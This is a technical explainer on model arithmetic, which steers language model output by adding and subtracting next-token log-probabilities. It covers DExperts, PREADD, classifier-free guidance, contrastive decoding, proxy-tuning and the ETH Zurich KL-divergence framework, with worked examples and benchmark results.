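# Model arithmetic: steering text by combining the next-word predictions of several language models or prompts

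## How next-token predictions can be added and subtracted

Model arithmetic steers a language model's text while the model is writing it. At every step, software takes the next-word predictions of several models, or of one model under several prompts, adds some, subtracts others, and picks the next word from the result. The method leaves the main model unchanged. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* and showed that several older systems can be written in the same notation.

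People use the method to increase or decrease an attribute, a property of text such as formality, positive sentiment or toxicity. For example, a company might want a chatbot that speaks simply to children, or a researcher might want a model to produce fewer insults without further training.

### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and every model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

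p(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over all tokens y in the vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to 1.

As a simplified example, consider a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens that is given the text "The film was". It assigns logits of 1.39 to "wonderful", 2.31 to "fine" and 1.80 to "awful". The exponentials of these logits are about 4, 10 and 6, and dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Adding 100 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because it would multiply every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A logit is therefore the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that all tokens share, so the arithmetic below gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities.

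The software then samples the next token by drawing one at random according to the probabilities, so "wonderful" comes up in one draw out of five on average. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so all later predictions depend on that token. It repeats this until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Two common settings, temperature and top_p, change how the next token is drawn. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives a range of 0 to 2, and higher values make the text more random. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "fine" in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.66. The top_p setting limits the draw to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability.

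### Multiplying is different from averaging

In model arithmetic, a formula is a weighted sum of log-probabilities from several models or prompts. The software computes this sum for every possible next token, applies the softmax, and samples. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Researchers call the result a product of experts, where an "expert" is any model in the product. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to a 1999 paper by Geoffrey Hinton.

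Averaging the models' probabilities gives similar results to multiplying them when the models roughly agree, but very different results when they don't. Suppose a model of enthusiastic text gives "wonderful", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and a model of gloomy text gives them 0.001, 0.399 and 0.6. The average is about 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, so either extreme remains quite likely. The product, with a weight of one half on each model, is about 0.05, 0.89 and 0.05, because "fine" is the only word to which both models give a substantial probability.

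Chan and colleagues describe the product as seeking consensus and the average as seeking coverage. If one model gives a token zero probability, the product does too, but the average still gives it some probability as long as another model does. In their tests on text generation tasks, the product and other consensus-seeking rules consistently did better than averaging.

The total of the weights also matters. If the software adds the log-probabilities of the plain film model to themselves, it squares every probability, and "fine" rises to 0.66 even though the two sets of predictions are identical. Setting the temperature to 0.5 has the same effect. Dekoninck and colleagues remove this effect by dividing the sum by the total of the weights. In the example that follows, the weights are 2 and −1, so the total is 1 and the division changes nothing.

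### Going past the prompted model

Subtraction is where the method does something that a prompt cannot. Let the plain model give "wonderful" 0.2, "fine" 0.5 and "awful" 0.3, as before. Now put an instruction to be positive in front of the same text, and let the model under this prompt give 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The formula takes twice the log-probability under the prompt and subtracts the plain log-probability:

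- For "wonderful", 2 × (−0.693) − (−1.609) = 0.223, and the exponential of this is 1.25.
- For "fine", 2 × (−0.916) − (−0.693) = −1.139, which gives 0.32.
- For "awful", 2 × (−2.303) − (−1.204) = −3.401, which gives 0.033.

Dividing each by their total, 1.603, gives probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The new distribution lies beyond the prompted model's, on the side away from the plain model's. This is extrapolation, which means choosing weights that push the output past any of the combined models in the direction they differ.

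The formula can also be understood through ratios. The prompt multiplied the probability of "wonderful" by 2.5, that of "fine" by 0.8 and that of "awful" by one third. The formula applies the same multiplication a second time and rescales. The strength is the number of times the multiplication is applied, and it need not be a whole number. Papers write it as lambda, alpha or omega. The table shows how the probabilities of the three tokens change as the strength increases.

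| Strength | "wonderful" | "fine" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain model) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 1 (prompted model) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 |

The same calculation fails if it uses probabilities instead of their logarithms. Doubling the prompted probability of "awful" and subtracting the unprompted one gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, but a probability can't be negative. Logarithms avoid this problem because the exponential of any number is positive.

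Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate this formula by asking Llama-2-Chat-13b, an open model from Meta, for something interesting about pandas. With a prompt for formality, the model began its reply with "Certainly!" and called pandas fascinating creatures. When they doubled the formally prompted model's predictions and subtracted the plain model's, the reply addressed the reader as "user" and introduced the giant panda by its Latin name.

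Extrapolation can damage fluency because it can greatly raise the probability of rare tokens. Suppose the film example had a fourth word, "sublime", with a probability of 0.00001 under the plain model and 0.001 under the prompt. The prompted model would write it about once in a thousand draws, but the formula gives it a value of 0.001² / 0.00001 = 0.1, about 6 per cent of the total. "Sublime" is a sensible word here, but the formula would raise a misspelling or a stray fragment just as much if the ratio between its two probabilities were equally large.

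Researchers therefore check steered text with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a given model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigns to the text's tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is taken as a sign of more fluent text. Dekoninck and colleagues measured toxicity together with perplexity under the unsteered model. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency because dull, repetitive text can score very well. Steered text also departs from the unsteered model on purpose, so some rise in perplexity is expected even when the writing is good.

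### Three ways of steering

Prompt-only steering means asking for the attribute in the prompt and sampling from the model unchanged. It requires only the ability to send a prompt and read the reply. However, it gives no numerical control over the attribute's strength, and Dekoninck and colleagues point out that natural language is a vague way to specify it. Prompts can also backfire when used to exclude something. For example, telling a model not to mention cats may make it more likely to mention them.

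Classifier guidance uses a second program, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a text has the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given the attribute is proportional to the probability of the text times the probability of the attribute given the text. If a classifier gives the three continuations of "The film was" scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, multiplying these by the plain probabilities and rescaling gives 0.39, 0.54 and 0.07. The technique needs the model's probabilities for the candidate tokens and a classifier for the attribute, usually one trained for the purpose. Scoring every token in a real vocabulary would take far too long, so Dekoninck and colleagues run the classifier only on the most likely candidates and give all other tokens the score of the text so far.

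Combining predictions, as in the worked example, requires the full next-token distribution of every model or prompt in the formula, over one shared vocabulary, at every step. No training is needed when prompts supply the attributes. Each term in the formula ordinarily requires another model run for each token. Two prompts given to the same model automatically share a vocabulary, but models from different makers may not, because they split text into tokens differently. Chan and colleagues get around this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities over bytes, the units in which computers store text.

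### Who can see the full distribution

The formula requires the full set of token probabilities from each run because it uses the plain model's probability for tokens like "sublime", which may well rank below hundreds of others in that model. A list of only the most likely tokens from each run would leave "sublime" out.

Commercial interfaces provide such a list at best. OpenAI returns log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and a token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder −9999. Its newer models are more restrictive. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting them unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol does not. The changelog's entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November,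 does not mention log-probabilities.

Older models in the same line have returned log-probabilities inconsistently. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, developers found that GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more alternatives often failed with a server error on GPT-5.2 and later models.

Anthropic's and Google's interfaces also limit access to log-probabilities. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude models with OpenAI's software, lists requests for log-probabilities as "ignored" and the matching field in the reply as always empty. Google once promoted the feature and published a step-by-step guide to it, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt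 reported that the newer models no longer returned log-probabilities. A reply confirmed this for all "3.X" models and described it as intended. Users in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that the feature had stopped working overnight.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no such limit. The serving software vLLM returns log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary when the user sets one parameter to −1. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* documents an option that returns the logits and lists custom decoding as a use for them. Someone who runs the model can also change the sampling step directly, which is more practical than sending a request to a company for each token. Outside researchers therefore work with open-weight models. Dekoninck and colleagues used Llama-2-13b, Pythia-12b and MPT-7b, among others. Companies can apply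 the same arithmetic to their own closed models.

### One attribute brings others

The formula for the panda reply contains only the ratio between two distributions, and that ratio reflects everything that changed when the prompt changed, not just formality. The prompt asked for a formal tone, but the steered reply also came out more technical, as the Latin name shows. Dekoninck and colleagues observe that a subtracted term shifts the whole distribution even when only a few tokens matter for the attribute. If formal text also tends to be colder or longer, tokens that lead to colder or longer text will have higher ratios too, and raising the strength will usually amplify them as well. The same applies when a model, rather than a prompt, represents the attribute.

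## Experts, anti-experts and paired prompts: the first formulas, 2021 to 2023

The earliest of these formulas used trained models rather than prompts to represent an attribute. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combined a large base model, which writes the text, with two smaller models, an expert and an anti-expert. The expert is fine-tuned, or trained further, on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert on text with the unwanted one. The name stands for "decoding-time experts", where decoding is the step-by-step choice of tokens.

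### DExperts: two small models steer a large one

At each step all three models process the same text, and the software computes new logits for every token:

z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the base model's logit, z⁺ is the expert's, z⁻ is the anti-expert's, and α is the strength. In terms of probabilities, the formula divides the expert's probability for each token by the anti-expert's, raises that ratio to the power α, and multiplies the base model's probability by the result.

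In the film example, the base model gives "wonderful", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose a small model of positive reviews gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a small model of negative reviews gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The ratios of the positive model's probabilities to the negative model's are 4, 1 and 0.4. At strength 1 the steered probabilities are about 0.56, 0.35 and 0.08, and at strength 2 they are about 0.85, 0.13 and 0.01.

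Small models can steer a large one because they affect the result only through this ratio. A small model is worse than a large one at grammar, facts and staying on topic, but the expert and the anti-expert start as copies of the same model, so they share most of these weaknesses. If both give a word a tenth of the probability it should have, the ratio stays the same and their shared error doesn't change the base model's estimate. The ratio then reflects the difference between the two sets of training texts, so the sets should be alike in everything except the attribute.

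Liu and colleagues therefore trained both toxicity models on the same kind of text, online comments labelled by human annotators. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had marked as toxic. The base model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the smallest experts had 124 million.

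The software also limited the experts' influence. It kept only the base model's most likely tokens, which together held 90 per cent of the probability, before applying the formula. The experts could change the ranking of these tokens but could not restore any that had been removed.

In the main test, the models continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, with a strength of 2 and up to 20 tokens per continuation. Perspective API, an automatic tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The comparison included two older methods, PPLM and GeDi. PPLM uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state, while GeDi is a form of classifier guidance in which a small language model acts as the classifier.

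| Method | Average toxicity of the worst of 25 | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Diversity of three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
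| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.302 | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4 with the large experts, but diversity hardly changed, and human raters found the text as fluent as GPT-2's. The raters judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10 per cent more often than they judged it more toxic. The automatic scores showed a larger gap, probably because they are based on the most toxic of 25 continuations, while the raters compared single ones.

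The method needed little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training, it reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. It also worked on GPT-3 Ada, which the researchers could not download. Applying it to the 100 most likely tokens that OpenAI's interface then returned cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 51.5 to 11.1 per cent. Generation took two to three and a half times as long as with GPT-2 alone, depending on the size of the experts.

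For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained the two small models on fewer than 5,000 film reviews each and set the strength to 3.2. On neutral prompts, the share of positive continuations rose from 50 to 94 per cent, and perplexity rose from 29 to 46. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, the positive share rose from 0 to 36 per cent. On prompts that GPT-2 nearly always continued positively, steering towards negative sentiment cut the positive share from 99 to 36 per cent. The classifier that counted positive continuations was trained on the same collection of film reviews as the experts, which may have favoured DExperts. However, human raters also judged DExperts better than every alternative at reaching the target sentiment.

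The sentiment test also contains an early case of overlap between properties. Used alone, the positive expert turned 44 per cent of the negative prompts positive, more than DExperts did, but its text had a perplexity of 64 and tended to drift towards films, because its training texts were both positive and about films. In the full formula, the anti-expert, trained on negative film reviews, also makes film words more likely, so subtracting it removes much of this shared bias. Without a matching expert, the subtraction isolates the intended property less well. In the toxicity test, the version with only an anti-expert lost both fluency and diversity.

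### Prompts in place of trained experts

DExperts needs labelled text and two extra models for each attribute. Pei, Yang and Klein (2023), in *PREADD*, replaced them with a single model and a prefix, a sentence placed in front of the prompt. PREADD, short for "prefix-adaptive decoding", computes for each token x:

log P(x) + α[log P(x | prefix) − log P(x)]

P(x) is the token's probability without the prefix, and P(x | prefix) is its probability with the prefix. The earlier film example used this formula with a strength of 2.

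The strength can also be negative, which steers the text away from what the prefix describes. To make text less toxic, Pei and colleagues wrote a prefix stating that the following text contains stereotypes, threats or profanity, and set the strength to −1. The formula then squares the plain probability and divides it by the prefixed one. In the film example, a strength of −1 with the positive prompt gives "wonderful", "fine" and "awful" probabilities of about 0.05, 0.39 and 0.56. This method avoids instructions containing "not", and it worked better than they did in the researchers' tests.

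Strengths beyond about 2.5 in either direction tended to produce degenerate text, because the formula made nonsensical tokens more likely. Pei and colleagues saw this mainly when steering towards an attribute, and suggest removing unlikely tokens before applying the formula, as DExperts does.

### Classifier-free guidance for text

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, arrived at the same formula from image generation. Early image generators used a separate classifier to push a picture towards its description. Later ones removed the classifier, because by Bayes' rule the ratio P(picture | description) / P(picture) can do the same job, and the generator itself supplies both probabilities. For text, the resulting formula is:

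log P(x) + γ[log P(x | prompt) − log P(x)]

The strength γ does the same job as α in PREADD. For the second run, PREADD removes only the added prefix, but Sanchez and colleagues removed nearly the whole prompt, leaving its last token and whatever the model had written since. Their formula therefore strengthens the influence of everything in the prompt, including the question itself. Image generators need special training to work without a description, but language models don't, because they can continue any text.

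A negative prompt narrows the contrast by replacing the run without a prompt with a run whose prompt describes what to move away from. In a chatbot test, the negative prompt was the chatbot's standard instruction to write an appropriate response, and the positive prompt was the same instruction with a change such as "sad" in place of "appropriate". The difference between the two runs therefore came mainly from the requested mood.

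At a strength of 1.5, guidance raised scores on most of the standard benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model improved from 73.6 to 81.3 per cent, above the 77.9 per cent that Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had scored. On the science questions of SciQ, the same LLaMA model improved from 66.3 to 75.4 per cent. But all 15 models did worse on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and all four LLaMA models did worse on the trivia questions of TriviaQA and the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

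Higher strengths did harm in several settings:

- **Code.** On 164 Python tasks, the smallest CodeGen model solved 11.0 per cent at the first attempt without guidance, 11.8 per cent at a strength of 1.1 and 8.6 per cent at 2. With 100 attempts per task, even 1.1 was worse than no guidance, at 20.1 against 22.0 per cent. Guidance makes the attempts more alike, so fewer of them hit on an unusual solution.
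- **Step-by-step reasoning.** On arithmetic problems, low strengths raised accuracy. High strengths still gave answers in the right format, but the reasoning became worse and accuracy fell.
- **Chatbot instructions.** People compared guided and unguided replies without knowing which was which. At a strength of 3, they preferred the guided reply 75 per cent of the time for following the system instruction, and its relevance to the user's question did not suffer. From a strength of 4, relevance declined.

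Guidance also concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability, fell from 5.4 to 4.7 on average. Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability, but Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance changed the order of the top tokens, which temperature cannot do. With the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance raised the probability of words about dragons and Parisian buildings and lowered the probability of years such as "1913" and other places such as "Queensland".

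The second run roughly doubles the computation, so Sanchez and colleagues compared guided models with unguided ones twice their size. They found no significant difference on five of nine benchmarks, and each approach did better on two of the other four.

### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility cut-off

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) had already offered a solution to the problem of nonsensical tokens when PREADD appeared. It aimed to improve the general quality of generated text rather than to control a particular attribute. The method subtracts the log-probabilities of a small "amateur" model from those of a large expert in the same family, for example a 125-million-parameter model from a 13-billion-parameter one. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token that only the large model favours is often a good choice.

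The bare difference can give implausible tokens high scores. In one example, the large model gave the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the token received the highest score because the small model's probability was roughly 37,000 times lower. The difference can also score a token too low when it is the obvious choice. Both models split "unicorn" into two tokens, and after "unic" both gave the second token a probability of about 0.99. The difference was therefore almost zero, and worse tokens scored higher.

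Li and colleagues solved both problems with a plausibility cut-off. It keeps only tokens that are at least one tenth as likely as the most likely token under the large model. This removes "NetMessage". It also leaves the second half of "unicorn" as the only candidate, because no other token can have a probability above 0.01.

The cut-off would also have removed "sublime" from the earlier film example. The prompted model's most likely word had a probability of 0.5, so the threshold would have been 0.05, and "sublime" had only 0.001. The cut-off would have removed this good word along with any equally rare misspelling.

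The method failed without the cut-off. In a test with GPT-2 XL, removing it raised perplexity from 18 to about 200,000 and lowered the MAUVE score from 0.92 to 0.01. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

With the cut-off, human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as ordinary top_p sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. But for the fluency of stories by GPT-2 XL, they preferred ordinary sampling 49 per cent of the time and contrastive decoding 40 per cent.

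The choice of amateur also matters. Subtracting a model from itself gave very repetitive text because there was no contrast to use. A much cruder amateur, which predicted each word from the two before it, also gave poor results because its mistakes were unlike those of the large model. Subtraction also didn't help with summarising, where the small model's most likely outputs were already good.

Later papers usually give the expert a higher weight, writing the formula as (1 + α) times the expert's log-probability minus α times the amateur's. Some papers use α for the cut-off and β for the strength, and others do the reverse.

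### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, reused the DExperts formula to transfer the effects of fine-tuning from a small model to a large one. The expert was the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, and the anti-expert was the same model before its chat training. Adding the difference between their predictions to those of the 70-billion-parameter base model closed 88 per cent of the gap between that model and Meta's chat version, averaged over five measures. The same method closed 91 per cent of the gap for the 13-billion-parameter model.

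The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On school arithmetic problems, proxy-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 9.6 to 32.0 per cent, but Meta's chat version reached 51.8 per cent. On questions designed to invite common misconceptions, the proxy-tuned model gave truthful answers 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the chat version.

On the same questions, higher strengths kept making the answers more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at a strength of only 0.4. Liu and colleagues suggest that chat training also makes a model more likely to decline to answer, and that the formula amplifies this tendency.

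### The formulas since 2025

Researchers still use proxy-tuning, now often to transfer reasoning. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer a model 21 times its size, which raised the large model's scores on six mathematics, science and coding benchmarks by 21.5 per cent in relative terms. Training the small model to correct the large one's errors increased the gain to 24.2 per cent.

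Other work removes two practical limits of the method. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies the formula to bytes instead of tokens, so the models no longer need a shared vocabulary. This allowed a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the result beat both the unsteered Llama model and the small expert. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) needs no small models. It estimates from the training examples how fine-tuning would shift the large model's logits, and adds that estimated shift while the model writes.

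Contrastive decoding has spread further, and its cut-off remains in use. *LoopCD* (2026) applies it to models that pass each token through the same layers several times, using an earlier pass as the amateur. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) combines it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them at once. Two other papers use it to produce training data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) makes training text less toxic, and *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts a model that has had further training with the version before that training.

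Classifier-free guidance is not widely used when running large language models, according to *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the contrast during training instead. Guidance has also been applied to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several rounds and do not write strictly from left to right. One method gets its weaker predictions by masking the prompt. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the second run by applying guidance to the model's internal features.

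*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) controls attributes with word counts instead of expert models. Its system, SWAI, scores each token by how much more often it occurs in texts with the wanted attribute than in other texts. At each step, SWAI takes the 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores, which multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 before rescaling.

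An and colleagues compared SWAI with DExperts and prompting on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. On politeness, DExperts' output matched the intended class 69 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for prompting and 77 per cent for SWAI. On three reading levels, DExperts matched 35 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing, while prompting reached 37 per cent and SWAI 85 per cent. The Llama model had no instruction training, so the test is weak evidence of how well prompting works on a modern chatbot.

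Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, question whether the subtraction helps in one popular application, which is stopping models that describe images from mentioning objects that are not there. Contrastive methods run such a model a second time with a degraded input, such as a blurred image, and subtract the result. Bendre and colleagues found that the subtraction made words for absent objects more likely as often as it made them less likely, and that random noise of the same size worked at least as well. Most of the improvement in captions came from the plausibility cut-off, which pushes the model towards greedy decoding, where it always takes the most likely token.

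This criticism does not easily apply to the older experiments on text. In the DExperts toxicity test, unsteered GPT-2 had the same limit on unlikely tokens, so that limit cannot explain the drop in toxicity. In SWAI's tests, shuffling the scores among the tokens cut accuracy by 25 to 46 percentage points, so random changes did not work as well as the right ones. Greedy decoding does not explain the results of Li and colleagues either. With greedy decoding, their 13-billion-parameter model wrote continuations of news articles so repetitive that they scored 0.08 for diversity, compared with 0.94 for contrastive decoding.

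## The ETH Zurich framework: one notation for models, prompts and classifiers

DExperts, PREADD and classifier-free guidance each have their own formula. Dekoninck and colleagues at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university, derived one general rule that covers these formulas and allows new ones. They presented it in 2024 as a spotlight poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

In their notation, a letter stands for a list of log-probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. M is the plain model, and M_toxic is the same model with a prompt for toxic text. The formula M − 0.6 M_toxic subtracts 0.6 times the toxic-prompt log-probabilities from the plain model's. C stands for a classifier.

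### KL divergence

The general rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions P and Q, the definition is:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

For each token x, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, then average these logarithms using P's probabilities as weights. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise (Gibbs' inequality).

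In the film example, the divergence of the plain model from the enthusiastic one is the sum of a term each for "wonderful", "fine" and "awful", which is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.399) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.001) = −0.22 + 0.11 + 1.71 = 1.60. The "awful" term is large because the plain model often writes that word and the enthusiastic model almost never does. The divergence in the other direction is only 0.56, because the plain model gives a probability of at least 0.2 to each word that the enthusiastic model often writes.

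### The optimisation problem and its solution

Let Q1 to Qn be the input distributions, which come from different models or prompts, and let λ1 to λn be their weights. The framework looks for the output distribution P that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ1 KL(P‖Q1) + λ2 KL(P‖Q2) + … + λn KL(P‖Qn)

A positive weight rewards an output close to that input, and a negative weight rewards an output far from it. The solution is:

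P(x) = softmax of [λ1 log Q1(x) + … + λn log Qn(x)] / (λ1 + … + λn)

This is the weighted sum of log-probabilities that the earlier systems already used, divided by the total of the weights.

The proof takes four steps. Call the total of the weights S, and call the distribution in the solution R.

1. Every KL term contains the expression Σ P(x) log P(x). Together, these parts add up to S times that expression.
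2. The remaining parts contain the weighted sum of log Q1(x) to log Qn(x). By the definition of R, this weighted sum equals S × log R(x) plus a constant.
3. The whole sum is therefore S × KL(P‖R) plus a constant that does not depend on P.
4. By Gibbs' inequality, KL(P‖R) has its smallest value, zero, when P equals R. If S is positive, R is the solution.

For the formula 2 M_positive − M from the film example, the sum to minimise is 2 KL(P‖M_positive) − KL(P‖M). It equals 0.52 if the output P is the plain model M, and −0.26 if P is the prompted model M_positive. At the solution, with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, it falls to −0.47. This is lower than for the prompted model because moving P a little further from the plain model lowers −KL(P‖M) by more than it raises 2 KL(P‖M_positive).

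For positive weights, the result is older than the framework. Statisticians use the same solution, called the logarithmic pool, to combine the forecasts of several experts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits its connection with KL divergence to a 2009 paper by Abbas. The solution multiplies predictions because the framework uses KL(P‖Q). With KL(Q‖P), the best output is instead the weighted average of the probabilities, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves. That paper calls KL(P‖Q) "forward", while *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) calls it "reverse".

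Dekoninck and colleagues extend the older result by allowing weights to be negative and to vary from token to token. Their solution is optimal for each token taken separately, but not necessarily for a whole text.

### Why the weights must have a positive total

The last step of the proof fails if S is not positive. If S is negative, S × KL(P‖R) is smallest when the divergence is as large as possible. The best output would then put all its probability on the single token that is least likely under R, which is useless for writing text. If S is zero, the log P parts cancel, and the best output puts all its probability on the token with the highest weighted sum. The solution would also require dividing by zero.

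The theorem also requires every input to give every token a probability above zero, because zero has no logarithm. A softmax ensures this in principle. The weights may differ from token to token, but their total must be the same for every token. Dekoninck and colleagues consider this second condition mild, because one can adjust the weight of one input to make up any difference.

### What dividing by the total does

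Dividing by the total makes some formulas much stronger than they look. In M − 0.6 M_toxic, the weights add up to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives 2.5 log M − 1.5 log M_toxic, which one can rearrange as:

log M − 1.5 × (log M_toxic − log M)

This is the PREADD formula with a strength of −1.5. In general, subtracting a prompted model with weight w gives a strength of −w / (1 − w), whose magnitude grows rapidly as w approaches 1.

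| Formula | Total of the weights | Strength in PREADD's notation |
|---|---|---|
| M − 0.5 M_toxic | 0.5 | −1 |
| M − 0.6 M_toxic | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| M − 0.8 M_toxic | 0.2 | −4 |
| M − 0.96 M_toxic | 0.04 | −24 |
| M − 0.99 M_toxic | 0.01 | −99 |

The strength of −2.5, beyond which Pei and colleagues saw text degenerate, corresponds to a weight of only 0.71 in the ETH notation.

Adding a prompted model to the plain one, by contrast, can never push the output past the prompted model, however large the weight, because M + w M_formal gives a strength of w / (1 + w), which is always below 1. M + M_formal is halfway between the two models. In the panda example, it produced a reply beginning "Hello! As a helpful assistant", which is less formal than the prompted model's "Certainly!". Going past the prompted model requires a negative weight on the plain model, as in 2 M_formal − M.

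Dividing by the total weight also affects how older methods are written in the new notation. Dekoninck and colleagues write classifier-free guidance as M + λ M_a, where M_a is the model with the prompt. With the division, that form covers only strengths below 1. Sanchez and colleagues used a strength of 1.5 on most benchmarks, which can be written as 1.5 M_a − 0.5 M or as M_a − ⅓ M. The two are equivalent because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies their total by that number too, so the division cancels it.

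Dekoninck and colleagues argue that their framework gives the steering strength an intuitive meaning that earlier methods lacked. This is true of relative weights within one formula, since each weight sets how much closeness to one input counts. But a single weight does not show how strong its effect will be, because that depends on all the other weights.

### Union and intersection

A weighted sum of log-probabilities makes it hard to introduce words that one of the inputs rarely uses. If the plain model gives a token a very low probability, adding a second model that gives it a high probability will not raise the result much unless the second model has a very large weight. Dekoninck and colleagues therefore introduce the union operator, which gives each token the higher of its two probabilities and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. An intersection operator does the same with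 the lower probability.

The table applies the two operators to the enthusiastic and gloomy models from the film example, next to the product and the average.

| Distribution | "wonderful" | "fine" | "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic model | 0.6 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Gloomy model | 0.001 | 0.399 | 0.6 |
| Product with equal weights | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Union | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
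| Intersection | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.002 |

The union and intersection operators both follow from the theorem if the weights depend on the token. For the union, the input that gives a token the higher probability has a weight of 1 on that token and the other input has a weight of 0, so the weights add up to 1 for every token, as the theorem requires. Swapping the weights gives the intersection, which Dekoninck and colleagues discuss only briefly.

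The union behaves much like an average. A token's probability under the union is always between half and twice the average of its probabilities under the two models, so each model's most likely words remain available.

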